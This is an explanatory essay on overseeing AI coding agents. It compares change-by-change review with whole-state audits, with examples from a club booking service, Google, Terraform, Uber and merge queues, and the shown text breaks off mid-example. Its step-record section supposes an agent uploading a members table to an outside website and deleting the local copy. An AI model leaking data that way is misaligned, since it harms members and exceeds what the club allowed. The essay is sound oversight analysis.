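# Reviewing an AI agent's changes one at a time or auditing the whole result

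## What an agent changes and what a reviewer sees

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions, such as editing files or running commands. The code, data, settings, permissions and stored notes it changes stay changed after it stops. Everything that persists in this way is the system's *state*. An overseer can check the agent's work with a *diff-scoped review*, which examines each change as it arrives, with little or none of the unchanged state in view. The overseer can also use a *whole-state audit*, which examines the complete result, regardless of who produced it or when. Software teams used both methods on human work long before agents existed, and most of the vocabulary comes from those teams.

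### A small service and a five-line diff

Suppose a sports club runs a small web service for booking courts, with a login page, a booking page and a page where staff look up members. Behind these pages, it has a database of members and bookings, a log file that records failures, and a settings file that determines, among other things, who may read the log.

The staff want to be able to find people whose membership has lapsed, and the club gives the task to an agent. The agent edits a copy of the code and opens a *pull request*, which is a change submitted for review before anyone merges it. *Merging* makes the change part of the shared code that the club runs and that later work builds on. More generally, a *change* is one unit of work offered for acceptance, and it turns one state into the next. The reviewer gets a short description ("Let staff find lapsed members; log failed lookups") and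 a *diff*, the record of what the change adds, removes or alters:

```diff
-    return db.find("members", email=email, status="current")
+    member = db.find("members", email=email)
+    if member is None:
+        log.write("No member found for " + email)
+    return member
```

A minus marks a line the agent removed, and a plus marks a line it added. The old line searched for a current member with a given email address. The new lines search for any member, current or lapsed, and write the address to the log if the search finds nobody. The code matches its description, and a reviewer who sees only these five lines has little reason to object.

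Whether the change is safe depends mostly on things outside the diff. The five lines are in a function called `find_member`, which both the staff page and the login page call. The login page lets in anyone the function finds who has the right password. It used to check that the membership was current, but two weeks earlier another agent deleted that check as a duplicate. The deletion was correct at the time, because `find_member` returned only current members. Once the new change goes in, lapsed members can log in and book courts. The two changes, each sensible by itself, together break the club's requirement that only current members can book. Programmers call a requirement that must hold in every state an *invariant*.

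The effects of a change also depend on the existing data and settings. People who left the club and later rejoined have two rows in the members table under one address, and the new search may return the old row. Visitors sometimes type a password into the email box by mistake. The login page passes on whatever they typed, so passwords now end up in the log, which the settings let every staff account read. The agent didn't create the double rows or the loose setting. They are *inherited problems*, faults that were in the state before the change under review. They did no harm while the search skipped lapsed members and the log held nothing private. They are also *activated problems*, because this change made them matter.

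### How far a reviewer can look

Several intermediate scopes lie between the bare diff and the whole state. Most of them add *context*, meaning unchanged material that the reviewer sees along with the diff.

| Scope | What it brings into view at the club |
|---|---|
| Diff alone | The missing condition and the new log line |
| Diff with surrounding lines | The name of the function, `find_member` |
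| Whole changed files | A comment at the top of the file: "these functions return current members only" |
| Files that depend on the changed files | The login page, which relies on `find_member` to exclude lapsed members |
| Cumulative diff since the last audit | The deletion, two weeks earlier, of the login page's own check |
| Whole state | The double rows, the loose log setting and any other fault still present |

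These scopes extend a review in different ways, so one does not always contain another. Reading the dependent files shows the reviewer more of the code as it stands now. A *cumulative diff* covers a longer period, since it is the single diff between the last audited state, called the *baseline*, and the present one. Either method could have led a reviewer to the login fault, but neither would have shown the double rows. A cumulative diff also gives only the net difference, so it omits a file that an agent created on the Monday after the baseline and deleted that Thursday.

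Advinans' *What to look for in a code review*, a republished copy of Google's guide for its own reviewers, notes that review tools usually show only a few lines around the changed parts, and that a reviewer sometimes has to read the whole file. In its example, four new lines look harmless until the reviewer opens the file and finds them inside a 50-line method that now needs splitting up. According to the guide, reviewers should also consider the change in the context of the whole system, because most systems become complex "through many small changes that add up". This is much harder than opening a file, because the reviewer has to rely largely on memory for knowledge of the whole system.

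### Timing, and the record of the agent's steps

A review's scope is separate from its timing. Google requires a review of nearly every code change before the author may commit it, but a team could also read the same diff a day after merging and undo the change if it proved bad. A team can also audit the whole state early, by building what a merge would produce and examining all of it before accepting the merge. When teams run narrow checks early and wide ones rarely, the reason is usually that wide checks take more work. If a monthly audit finds the login fault after three weeks of improper bookings, its scope was wide enough and its schedule caused the delay.

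Besides the diff and the state, a reviewer can examine the record of an agent's steps, which lists the commands the agent ran, the files it opened and the data it sent elsewhere. Suppose the club's agent, while testing its search, had uploaded the members table to an outside website and then deleted its local copy. The diff would contain the same five lines and the club's systems would end in the same state, so a reviewer could find the leak only in the record of steps. But that record may contain nothing about the login page if the agent never opened it.

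### The same distinction in cloud settings

Companies that rent computers from a cloud provider often write the settings they want in text files and use a tool, such as HashiCorp's Terraform, to apply them. According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, Terraform reads the current settings of the objects it manages, compares them with the text files, and proposes actions that would make the two match. Colleagues can review this plan much as they would review a diff. HashiCorp warns that other changes made after the plan is produced may alter its final effect, and tells users to check the final plan again before applying it.

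HashiCorp's tutorial *Manage resource drift* shows what such a comparison reveals. Terraform first sets up a server with a firewall group that allows remote logins on port 22. The user then creates a second group without using Terraform, opens port 8080 in it to every address on the internet, and attaches it to the server in place of the first. Engineers call this kind of gap between recorded and real settings *drift*. The next comparison shows the swap, but the output gives only the identifiers of the two groups and hides 27 unchanged attributes of the server. A reader has to look elsewhere to learn which port the new group opens. The comparison would have missed a separate server created outside Terraform, because Terraform cannot detect drift in resources it does not manage, according to an older HashiCorp guide, *Detecting and Managing Drift with Terraform*.

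AWS Config, an inventory service from the cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS), starts by discovering the resources that exist in a customer's account, whatever tool created them. According to AWS's documentation, it then produces a snapshot with the details of every recorded resource and, every six hours, a history file covering only the resources that changed in that period. The customer's rules can run after each change or at regular intervals. The inventory covers only the types of resource that AWS Config supports and that the customer has chosen to record. A separate service, CloudTrail, records actions, and AWS notes that its logs show who made a request, when, and from which network address.

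A plan can also account for some of the live state. CloudFormation, AWS's own tool for planned changes, ordinarily compares the new settings file with the last one deployed and ignores drift. A reviewer could therefore approve a list of changes without learning that it would overwrite a manual emergency repair. In November AWS (2025) announced a three-way comparison between the new file, the last deployed file and the live settings. According to AWS's *Using drift-aware change sets*, some types of resource still get only the old comparison, and for passwords and other secrets the tool uses the previously deployed value instead of the live one.

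### From inspecting documents to reviewing changes

Formal code review began with whole documents. Fagan's 1976 paper, *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development*, described a procedure that IBM had applied to its own software. A team of about four people (a moderator, the designer, the programmer and a tester) took a complete piece of design or code. Each member studied it alone, then the team met and one member talked through it, covering every piece of logic at least once. For code, Fagan gave rates of 125 lines an hour for preparation and 150 for the meeting, and advised sessions of no more than two hours. One full inspection of systems software, from first briefing to final follow-up, took 90 to 100 people-hours.

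This procedure already included a choice between checking a change and checking the whole. If an inspection led to rework of more than five percent of the material, the team inspected all of the material again. Below that threshold, the moderator could decide to check only the rework. IBM's report form also had separate entries for errors in changed code and in the base code underneath.

Fagan's rates show why reviewers stopped reading everything. At those rates, four people would spend a total of about 12 person-hours preparing for and meeting over a 200-line change, and nearly 5,900 over a system of 100,000 lines. *An Industrial Experience Report on Retro-inspection* (2022) describes an enterprise that dropped Fagan inspection because it took too much time and money. It switched to lightweight review of source code, in which reviewers use a shared tool and need not meet. According to the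 report, the results were generally not as good as expected.

Open-source projects worked in a similar way. *Open source software peer review practices*, a study of the Apache web server project, found early and frequent reviews of "small, independent, complete contributions". *Peer Review on Open-Source Software Projects*, by Rigby, German and colleagues, likewise found that experts in the area concerned gave regular feedback on small changes. It judged this practice drastically different from traditional inspection. Independence matters because a reviewer can judge an independent contribution on its own, whereas the club's two changes were safe or unsafe only in combination.

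*On the Need for a New Generation of Code Review Tools*, by Baum and Schneider, reports that change-based review, in which a unit of work such as one requested feature sets the scope, has also become the dominant style in industry. They drew on interviews with 24 software professionals from 19 companies, who often complained that large changes were hard to understand and review. Reviewers also lose concentration after a while, which limits how much they can review well in one sitting. Baum and Schneider would keep each change at its "smallest natural size" rather than make it as small as possible, because very small changes bring overhead and duplicate work.

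Google's *Small CLs* says 100 lines is usually reasonable for a changelist (CL), Google's term for a change, and 1,000 is usually too large. The number of files also matters, since 200 lines may be fine in one file but too much across 50. Elsewhere, Google puts the limit for a small change at about 200 lines and expects first comments within about a day. Small size also lets a single reviewer handle almost every change, and Google says the process could not scale otherwise.

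In the same guidance, Google concedes that small changes, though easier to digest one by one, are "more difficult to comprehend within a larger scheme". Google also reminds authors that the reviewer often has no context, and suggests sending code and the configuration that uses it as separate changes. If different people review the parts, it advises telling each group about the other change. At the club, such a split could easily send the new log line to one reviewer and the log's access setting to another.

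Reviewers see even less of the whole result when there are many changes. Google has long had tools that generate changes automatically, and it asks reviewers of those changes not to widen the scope of their comments, because the person running the tool may have hundreds of changes open at once. AI agents can produce a similar number of changes, and theirs are far less uniform. Wang and Liu (2026) observe in *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* that one software change may now involve several agents, tasks and code submissions, and may also alter data formats, configuration and the instructions given to AI systems.

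Their example is a shop whose orders are either active or cancelled, and which later needs a third status, expired, for orders that nobody paid for in time. One agent adds the status to the server while another updates the software that customers' programs use to connect to it. If the two agents work from different versions of what the statuses mean, each piece can be correct by itself but the combination wrong. The shop is hypothetical, but the error has the same structure as the club's login fault, and a reviewer who reads either piece alone has no error to find. Someone has to review more than one piece at a time, and each wider scope adds more to read. Anyone who oversees an agent therefore needs to know which harms each scope misses and how much more reading it would take to catch them.

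## When checking each change is enough

An overseer who reads every change but never the whole system can still keep it safe, as long as the system is safe at the start and the overseer approves only changes that keep it safe. This argument is a proof by induction.

### The induction and its two premises

Let s₀ be the state at the start and d₁, d₂, …, dₙ the changes, in the order in which the team accepts them. Change d₁ turns s₀ into s₁, d₂ turns s₁ into s₂, and so on up to sₙ. Let I be an invariant, such as the club's requirement that only current members can book. The argument runs:

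1. I holds in s₀.
2. For every k from 1 to n, if I holds in sₖ₋₁, then I holds in sₖ.
3. Therefore I holds in sₙ.

Nobody has to look at sₙ, however large it is. Database designers rely on the same reasoning for transactions, groups of operations that a database carries out as a unit. Bailis, Fekete and colleagues (2014) write in *Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems (Extended Version)* that if each transaction preserves correctness by itself, running the transactions one after another preserves it too.

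Reviewing changes cannot establish the first premise. Someone must have audited s₀, or s₀ must be so simple that its safety is obvious. Bailis and colleagues require the initial database to satisfy the invariant, which is usually easy because the database starts out empty. A team that gives an agent a ten-year-old codebase has no such starting point. If I is already false in s₀, the second premise places no requirement on d₁, so a change that leaves I false will pass. At the club, "one row per email address" was false before any agent made changes, so every later change could leave it false and still pass a test of preservation.

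The second premise depends on facts that the diff may not contain. At the club, the requirement holds while either the login page's own check or the condition inside `find_member` remains:

| Login page's check | Condition in `find_member` | Can only current members book? |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | Yes |
| Deleted | Present | Yes |
| Present | Deleted | Yes |
| Deleted | Deleted | No |

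The same five-line diff can take the club from the first row to the third, which is safe, or from the second row to the fourth, which is not. A reviewer can't tell which case applies from the diff alone, however carefully they read it.

The club could avoid this problem by adopting a stricter invariant, that `find_member` returns only current members, as already documented in the comment at the top of the file. A reviewer could then tell from the diff alone that deleting the condition breaks the invariant. The stricter invariant would also forbid some harmless changes, including this one in a system where the login page still does its own check. Under it, the agent would have had to write a separate function for the staff page.

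### The first bad change

The induction also implies that if a system starts safe and ends up unsafe, at least one change turned a safe state into an unsafe one. Suppose I holds in s₀ and fails in sₙ, and let sₖ be the first state in which I fails. This state cannot be s₀, so a state sₖ₋₁ comes before it, and I holds there. Change dₖ is therefore such a change.

If I is either true or false in every state, and a "harmless" change is one that preserves I in the state it is applied to, then harmless changes never add up to a harmful result. When the result is harmful, at least one change that looked harmless was not. At the club, that change was the five-line diff, although the deletion two weeks earlier had made it dangerous. This does not settle whether the author of the change that made I false should answer for the result.

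Programmers use this result to track down faults. Most software teams record the history of their code with Git, whose `git bisect` command takes one good version and one bad version and searches between them. It picks a version near the middle, the user or a script tests it, and about half of the candidates drop out. *Fighting regressions with git bisect* (Couder, 2009) shows a search through the history of the Linux operating system with 10,928 versions left to test, which takes roughly 14 more steps. Each step tests one property of a complete version, so nobody has to read thousands of diffs to find a bad change.

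Couder chooses the best version to test next by assuming that there is only one first bad version, that all its descendants are bad, and that all other versions are good. Real histories can violate these assumptions. If a fault appeared, was fixed and later came back, a search along a single line of versions will still find a change that introduced the fault, but it may be the later one. Some versions also can't be tested because they don't compile, so the search may end with several possible first bad versions.

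Gradual harms are more difficult because "unsafe" has no sharp boundary. *Keeping Master Green at Scale* (Ananthanarayanan, Saeida Ardekani et al., 2019) describes a case at Uber. Shortly before launching a new version of the riders' app, engineers merged hundreds of changes within minutes. Each change had passed its tests, but together they made the app substantially slower. Engineers spent several hours bisecting the changes to get a short list of culprits, and had to block new merges in the meantime because these were making the problem worse.

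A team can set a limit, such as requiring the app to start within two seconds, and some change will be the first to exceed it. But if 300 changes each add 5 milliseconds, that change did no more harm than the other 299, and undoing it saves only 5 milliseconds. Limiting each change to 10 milliseconds doesn't solve the problem either, because 300 changes could still add three seconds, so someone has to measure the total.

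### The frame rule

A reviewer who must judge a change against the state would like to know how much of the state matters. Separation logic, a formal system for proving facts about programs that alter memory, has an exact answer for one kind of state. O'Hearn (2019), in *Separation Logic*, who developed the logic with John Reynolds and others, describes its frame rule as the key to reasoning about large programs:

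```text
     {P} C {Q}
-------------------
 {P * R} C {Q * R}
```

Anyone who has proved the statement above the line may conclude the statement below it. The symbols mean the following:

- C is a piece of program.
- P, the precondition, describes the memory that C needs before it runs.
- Q, the postcondition, describes that memory afterwards.
- {P} C {Q} means that if C starts in memory that fits P, it touches no existing memory outside the part P describes, and if it finishes, the result fits Q.
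- R, the frame, describes some other part of memory.
- The star means "and separately". P * R is true of a memory that splits into two parts with no overlap, one fitting P and the other fitting R.

The standard form of the rule has a side condition: C must not assign a new value to any variable that R mentions.

Take a memory with two cells, each containing 5, and let the variables x and y hold the addresses of these cells. The notation x ↦ 5 means that x holds the address of a cell containing 5, and the command [x] = 7 writes 7 into that cell. A fact about one cell is enough to start with:

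{x ↦ 5} [x] = 7 {x ↦ 7}

Choosing y ↦ 5 as the frame R gives:

{x ↦ 5 * y ↦ 5} [x] = 7 {x ↦ 7 * y ↦ 5}

The second cell still contains 5, and nobody had to examine what the command does to it. This conclusion depends on the star, because an ordinary "and" would allow x and y to point to the same cell, and writing 7 through x would then also change what y points to. The side condition is needed because the program could go on to run y = x. That would alter neither cell, but y would now hold the address of the first cell, and y ↦ 5 would be false.

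O'Hearn calls the cells that a piece of code accesses its *footprint*. Under his principle of local reasoning, a proof should need only the footprint, because "the value of any other cell will automatically remain unchanged". For a reviewer, C corresponds to the changed code and R to the rest of the system. The reviewer can skip R if it is separate and the changed code still satisfies the postcondition Q that other code relies on. The club's diff did not meet the second condition, because it broke the postcondition "returns current members only". When a postcondition changes, someone has to check everything that depended on the old one.

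### How Infer checks a diff

Infer, a tool that Facebook runs on its code, automates this kind of reasoning. It examines programs without running them. For each procedure (a named block of code that other code can call), it works out a precondition and a postcondition, which together form the procedure's *summary*. Programmers don't have to write the summaries. As Calcagno, Distefano and colleagues, in *Moving Fast with Software Verification*, explain, Infer finds them by solving a puzzle at each step of the code:

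H * A ⊢ H′ * F

Here H describes the memory established so far, H′ describes what the next step needs, and ⊢ means "implies". Infer has to find the missing part, A, and the leftover part, F. It adds A to the procedure's precondition, and the frame rule lets it carry F past the step unchanged.

O'Hearn works through two commands, [x] = y followed by [y] = x, which make two cells point to each other. The analysis starts from empty memory. The first command needs a cell at x, so the analysis adds that missing cell to the precondition. The second command needs a cell at y, so the analysis adds that too, and the command leaves the cell at x unchanged. In the resulting summary, the code starts with separate cells at x and y and leaves each containing the other's address.

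Infer then works upwards through the program. When one procedure calls another, Infer uses the called procedure's summary instead of analysing its code again. Each night it analysed all of Facebook's latest Android and iPhone code, which could take more than four hours, and stored the summaries. When a programmer submitted a diff, Infer analysed only the modified functions and those that depended on them, and used the stored summaries for the rest. Calcagno and colleagues needed a report within ten minutes on average, on codebases of millions of lines with thousands of diffs a day.

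Suppose a diff changes a function so that it sometimes returns null, the marker for "no object". Infer recomputes the function's summary, analyses its callers again, and can warn about a caller in an untouched file that would crash on a null. This quick check can find problems outside the diff because a slower analysis of the whole codebase has already summarised the unchanged code.

Infer looked for a few kinds of error, mainly using null objects and failing to release memory or other resources. Calcagno and colleagues caution that Infer's guarantees hold only within a mathematical model. The model left out concurrency, where parts of a program run at the same time, and dynamic dispatch, where the program selects which procedure to call as it runs. Infer could therefore miss errors even of the kinds it looked for.

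Checking only what a change affects can save work when parts of the program are independent. *Difference Verification with Conditions*, by Beyer, Jakobs and Lemberger, describes a method that starts from an already verified program and checks only the runs that a change could affect. If the change is in one branch of an if-statement, runs through the other branch need no new check. A change to a global declaration or an early assignment can affect every run, in which case the method saves nothing. The nine test programs the researchers first picked were so tightly coupled that any reasonable change affected the whole program, so they had to join programs in pairs to get test cases with independent parts. For one such pairing, a verification tool settled 2,446 of 3,640 tasks when it checked only the affected runs and 2,024 when it checked everything, under the same time limit.

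### Unwritten rules and shared state

Infer can check every diff against the same invariants because programmers agree that a program shouldn't crash on a missing object. But most requirements are specific to one system, and often nobody has written them down. Bailis and colleagues warn that their method protects only the invariants that programmers supply, so a system can pass the analysis and still behave incorrectly if the list is incomplete.

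Databases have let designers declare some invariants since 1976. The club could declare that each email address appears in only one row, and the database would reject a second row from any person or agent. The club would first have to remove the existing duplicate rows, as the first premise requires. The club has no comparable way to declare that the log must never contain a password. A reviewer could check the five-line diff against every rule the club had written down and still approve the new log line.

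Shared mutable state, which several parts of a system can alter, causes a different failure because the frame rule needs separate parts. According to an early paper on the logic, quoted by O'Hearn, changing a cell that several pointers lead to "may affect the values of many syntactically unrelated expressions". Programmers try to prevent this through encapsulation, keeping data where only one module can reach it. Banerjee and Naumann, in *Local Reasoning for Global Invariants, Part II*, explain that a module can safely hide its invariants if they depend only on encapsulated state. They add that encapsulation is problematic in contemporary software because programs share mutable objects in so many ways.

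Databases, log files and settings are shared state on a larger scale. The setting that opens the log to all staff is not in the club's code, so even a perfect proof about the function's memory would not show who can read the passwords.

### Changes that pass alone and fail together

In the induction, each change is checked against the state left by the previous change. Agents that work in parallel usually start from the same state, s₀, and test their work against it. If d₁ merges first, d₂ is applied to s₁, where nobody has tested it.

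*Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) describes a service that keeps prices in a database. One agent adds a cache, a temporary store of past price lookups, and makes the existing update function clear the cached copy. A second agent, starting from the same original code, adds a function that updates many prices at once by writing straight to the database. Each change works on its own, and Git merges them without a conflict. But if the service caches a price of 100 and a bulk update then sets it to 80, the next lookup still returns 100. The first agent's change created an invariant, that every price update must clear the cache, and the second agent had no way to find this out.

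*AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) sorts such collisions into three layers. In a textual conflict, the merging tool cannot combine the edits and stops. In a build conflict, the tool combines the edits, but the result fails to compile or fails an automatic analysis. In a semantic conflict, the result compiles, but the two changes rest on contradictory assumptions, as with the cached price.

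Estimates of how often changes that pass separately fail together vary widely with the tasks tested. Xia and colleagues had agents redo 417 pairs of merged pull requests from Django, a framework for building websites, and ran the same tests on each agent's work alone and on the combination. A test that had passed for each change alone failed on the combination in only one of 834 runs. They then built tasks in which a scripted change altered a Django function that the agent's own work had to call, and 105 of 108 runs failed. A short, accurate message about the other change prevented failure in 89 of the 108. Neither failure rate is an estimate for everyday work, because the real pull requests had already been through development and review, which may have made them compatible, and the constructed tasks forced a conflict.

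Uber's figures come from changes being merged into shared code. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues counted a real conflict when the earlier changes worked without the last one and the last one worked without them, but all of them together broke the build or its tests. Over nine months, two concurrent changes to the same logical part of the code had a 5 percent chance of a real conflict, and 16 such changes had a 40 percent chance. These figures would not include a conflict that no test detected.

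### Merge queues

A merge queue puts parallel changes in order. GitHub's *Managing a merge queue* describes how this works on GitHub, a website where teams store code and review proposed changes, called pull requests. When the first request joins the queue, the queue makes a temporary copy of the main code with that request applied, and the team's automatic tests run on the copy. For the second request, it makes a copy with both requests applied. If both copies pass, both requests merge. If the first copy fails, the queue drops the first request and makes a new copy with only the second, because the second request had been tested only in combination with the first.

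The queue therefore tests each request in the state it will enter, as the second premise requires. The tests still have to cover the invariant. In the pricing example, the queue would catch the fault only if a test looked up the same price before and after a bulk update. The queue reruns only automatic checks, so a human approval given before the other request merged still counts.

Administrators can choose to let a group of requests merge even when some of them have failed, provided that the copy containing the whole group passes. This setting helps teams whose tests sometimes fail at random. It ensures that the final state passes, but the states in between may be broken.

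The induction also assumes that applying a change produces the state the reviewers expected. GitHub (2026) reported a fault on April 23 that broke this assumption. When a group held more than one pull request and the team used "squash" merging, which condenses each request into a single recorded version, later merges could undo changes that had already gone in. The fault affected 658 repositories and 2,092 pull requests, and reviewers could not have foreseen the result even if they had read every diff correctly.

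Testing changes strictly in order is slow. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues calculate that with 1,000 changes a day and 30 minutes of tests for each, the last change in a simple queue would wait more than 20 days. Uber's SubmitQueue therefore starts tests before earlier ones finish. Covering every possible outcome for n waiting changes would take 2ⁿ − 1 builds, or seven for three changes, so a statistical model picks the builds most likely to be useful. Another component identifies independent changes and lets them merge in parallel. According to *CI at Scale* (2025), later improvements cut Uber's computing resources for these tests by about 53 percent and the 95th-percentile waiting time by 37 percent.

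### When changes need no order

Bailis and colleagues give an exact condition under which parallel changes are safe without a queue. In their setting, a database has several copies that each accept transactions independently and later merge their states. Two copies start from the same valid state, and each runs any sequence of permitted transactions that keeps the invariant I true at every step. This produces states Dᵢ and Dⱼ, which merge into Dᵢ ⊔ Dⱼ. The transactions are *invariant confluent* with respect to I if I holds in Dᵢ ⊔ Dⱼ for every pair of states that can be produced this way.

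Their theorem states that this condition is both necessary and sufficient. If it holds, the copies can keep accepting transactions without consulting each other, end up with the same data and never violate I. If it fails, no design can guarantee all of this. The answer depends on the operation and the invariant together, as their payroll examples show:

| What the copies do independently | Invariant | Safe without coordination? |
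|---|---|---|
| Add employees with chosen ID numbers | ID numbers are unique | No: Stan and Mary can both get number 5 |
| Add employees, each copy using its own range of numbers | ID numbers are unique | Yes |
| Remove users | ID numbers are unique | Yes |
| Remove users | At least one user remains | No: each copy can remove a different one of the last two |

The club's two changes resemble the last row. Each removes one of two safeguards, and the invariant holds only if one remains. Two agents working in parallel would each see the other safeguard in place and correctly conclude that their own deletion was safe. These changes have to be made one at a time, and the second has to be checked against the state left by the first.

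Bailis and colleagues assume that the designer knows the transactions in advance. A payroll program, for example, has a fixed list of operations that a designer can work through. A coding agent can make almost any edit, so a team cannot establish the condition for everything the agent might do, though it could for an agent that can only add bookings. Checking changes in pairs may not be enough. In practice, every unsafe combination that Bailis and colleagues came across could be reproduced with just two transactions, but they don't rule out cases that need more. Xia and colleagues note that a failure may require three or more changes even when every pair works. If the club had three safeguards and needed one, any two agents could each safely remove a different one, but the requirement would fail if a third agent removed the last.

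## How harm can be spread over harmless-looking changes

When two agents each remove one of two safeguards, a reviewer who sees only one of the deletions finds nothing wrong. Harm can also be divided among changes in other ways, each of which needs a different check. The table lists four kinds of division, with a test for recognising each.

| Kind | What happens | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Accumulation | Each change does a little harm, and the total is large | Undoing any one change leaves almost all of the harm |
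| Interaction | Changes that are sound separately do harm together | Undoing any one of them removes the harm, and an auditor would have had no fault to report before the last one arrived |
| Activation | A change makes an inherited weakness reachable | An auditor could have reported the weakness before the change arrived |
| Omission | A change makes an untouched line wrong, and nobody updates it | The line was right before the change, and updating it removes the harm |

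These tests classify a harm that someone has already found, and one harm can meet more than one of them. The club's login fault is an interaction between two deletions and also an omission, because the second agent should have put the membership check back on the login page.

### Accumulation

Suppose 200 changes each make a program 0.5 percent slower. A task that took one second at the start takes 1.005 seconds after the first change and about 2.7 seconds (1.005²⁰⁰) after the last. The delays compound because each change slows an already slowed program, so the task takes longer than the 2 seconds that simple addition would give.

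A reviewer who times each change may not detect the slowdown, because running times vary. If they typically vary by 2 percent from run to run, the reviewer needs about 128 runs of the old version and 128 of the new before a 0.5 percent difference is twice its standard error (the uncertainty in the measured difference). One run of the version before all the changes and one of the version after them would reveal the total slowdown. *Automated Identification of Performance Changes at Code Level* (2023) found that changes smaller than the normal variation can be measured reliably only with many virtual machines (the software environments that run the programs). It warns that small slowdowns "may pile up".

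*ServiceLab* (Chow, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a platform that Meta built to test code changes for slowdowns, sometimes as small as 0.01 percent. About 6,900 slowdowns of that size would double a program's running time, but even one would waste the equivalent of 100 machines on a service that uses a million. Each year the platform detects slowdowns that could otherwise waste millions of machines.

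Some code-search tools store each piece of code as an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. To save computation, they recompute the list only when an edit seems important enough. *Which Code Changes Need Re-embedding?* (2026) warns that a rule that judges each update separately can let moderate edits add up until they alter the search results. It also reports edits that cancelled each other out, which a tool can detect exactly and with little computation by comparing the final code with the original.

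Complexity is harder to measure. Google's *Simplicity*, a chapter by its reliability engineers, observes that each change may be relatively simple while the whole system becomes overwhelming. The added complexity often makes work harder for people who come to the system later, so the person who adds it may not notice. Google's display advertising business had combined several products, some from companies it had bought, and its engineers at one point added tests to make sure no request could circulate among them forever.

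More context does little to expose accumulation, because a reviewer who reads the entire program still sees only one small addition to it. A cumulative diff shows all 200 additions together, and timing the baseline and current versions gives the total slowdown. The baseline has to stay fixed, because a team that compares each version only with the previous one will see a slowdown of 0.5 percent every time. A whole-state audit can establish that the program takes 2.7 seconds, but the auditor needs a limit or an earlier measurement to know that this is too slow.

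Philosophers disagree about whether such a small step can be judged apart from the series it belongs to. Derek Parfit raised the question in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) with the case of the "harmless torturers". *Small Impacts and Imperceptible Effects* (Spiekermann 2014) uses a simplified version in which a thousand torturers each press a button once, adding one volt to a single victim's electric shock. The victim can't feel the difference one volt makes, but 1,000 volts is excruciating. Judged only by its own effect on the victim's pain, each press is harmless. Parfit concluded that a harmless press can still be wrong if it belongs to a set of presses that jointly cause harm. Shelly Kagan objects that the appeal to the set is unnecessary. The victim denies being in pain at the start and reports pain at the end, so some press must change the answer, and each press has a chance of being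 that one. Spiekermann, following Julia Nefsky, replies that the victim's answer can change between two steps that feel the same. Part of this dispute doesn't arise for software, because a clock can register a delay that no user notices. A reviewer can therefore measure one change's share of the harm, but whether that share is acceptable still depends on how many similar changes there will be.

### Interaction

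In an earlier version of the club's service, which has no login page, visitors book a court by entering a name and a time. Some bookings fail, so an agent adds a line that logs every request, meaning everything the visitor's browser sends. No page asks for a password, and the reviewer approves the change. Months later, another agent adds a login page. The page checks passwords correctly and never stores them in readable form, so a second reviewer approves it. From then on, every login writes a password to the log. Neither diff shows this on its own, because the logging code is in the first and the password code is in the second.

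The harm that two changes do only in combination can be written as a formula. Let H be the harm of a state. H(none) is the harm of the starting state, H(a) and H(b) are the harms with only change a or only change b applied, and H(a,b) is the harm with both. If the harms simply added up, the two changes together would raise H by the sum of what each raises it by alone:

H(a,b) − H(none) = [H(a) − H(none)] + [H(b) − H(none)]

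The interaction term is the left side minus the right side:

H(a,b) − H(a) − H(b) + H(none)

Suppose 40 members log in each day, and let H be the number of passwords written to the log per day. With a as the logging change and b as the login page, the first three values below are zero:

| State | H |
|---|---|
| Neither change | 0 |
| Logging only | 0 |
| Login page only | 0 |
| Both | 40 |

The interaction term is 40 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 40. It equals the error a reviewer makes by judging b, the login page, without knowing about a. That reviewer estimates the added harm as H(b) − H(none) = 0, but the login page adds H(a,b) − H(a) = 40.

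The interaction term can also be negative. If one change lets all staff read a log that contains passwords, and another removes the passwords from it, the second change prevents the harm of the first. An agent that later undoes the second change would bring the harm back. The term also depends on the scale. The 200 slowdowns interact a little when measured in seconds, which is why they add more than one second in total, but on a logarithmic scale they add up without interacting.

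Checking every combination of changes quickly becomes impractical. A hundred changes make 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. At one minute each, the pairs would take more than 82 hours and the triples almost 2,700. Most combinations are harmless, but a reviewer may not know in advance which ones they can skip.

Checking changes in pairs would not be enough either. Google describes a loop among three parts of its own network. Programs used a service called Svelte to find the addresses of other services, and they found Svelte's own address through another service, pDNS. They reached pDNS through a load balancer, which spreads requests over several servers, and the load balancer used Svelte to find the pDNS servers. Any two of these dependencies would have been harmless, but with all three in place, Google could not have restarted the system after a complete shutdown. The problem was normally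 invisible because some running copy always had the necessary addresses. Google says it introduced the loop unintentionally and recognised the risk only later.

AI agents often work at the same time, so their changes have many chances to interact. In *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, 79.4 percent of agents' pull requests overlapped in time with others. The researchers replayed the merges of 747 pairs and found textual conflicts in 19.8 percent of pairs from the same agent and 41.7 percent of pairs from different agents. The study did not measure failures like the club's password fault, which would cause no textual conflict.

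In *Keeping Passwords Secure* (2019), Canahuati, then Facebook's vice president for engineering, security and privacy, wrote that a routine security review in January had found readable user passwords in internal storage, although the company designed its login systems to make passwords unreadable. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2019), a security news site, employees had built applications that logged the passwords, in some cases as far back as 2012, and thousands of employees could search them. Facebook expected to notify hundreds of millions of people and said it had found no evidence of abuse. Canahuati does not describe the individual changes, so the cause may have been a plain mistake in one of them. Whatever the cause, the passwords stayed there for years until someone examined the stored data. In April, Facebook announced that it had discovered more logs and raised its estimate of affected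 Instagram users from tens of thousands to millions.

More context exposes an interaction only if it includes both pieces of code involved. The reviewer of the club's login page would have had to trace what happens to every request, possibly into a file that the login page doesn't reference. A cumulative diff contains both the login page and the logging line if both were added after the baseline, but it would miss the fault if the logging line was older. A whole-state audit examines a single state that already contains all the accepted changes, so it doesn't have to work through thousands of combinations. An auditor could read the code or search the log for passwords, but would have to think of doing so.

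### Activation

Activation resembles interaction in that the harm requires both the old weakness and the new change, but in activation the old weakness was already a fault. Whether it was a fault can be a matter of judgement. A strict auditor might have objected to logging whole requests even before the club had a login page, and would then call the password leak a case of activation rather than interaction.

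A clearer case occurred on December 5, 2025, at Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic between websites and their visitors. According to Cloudflare (2025), its engineers were increasing how much of each request its firewall holds for inspection, from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte, to protect customers against a newly announced vulnerability. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size. The tool had no effect on customers' traffic, so the engineers turned it off.

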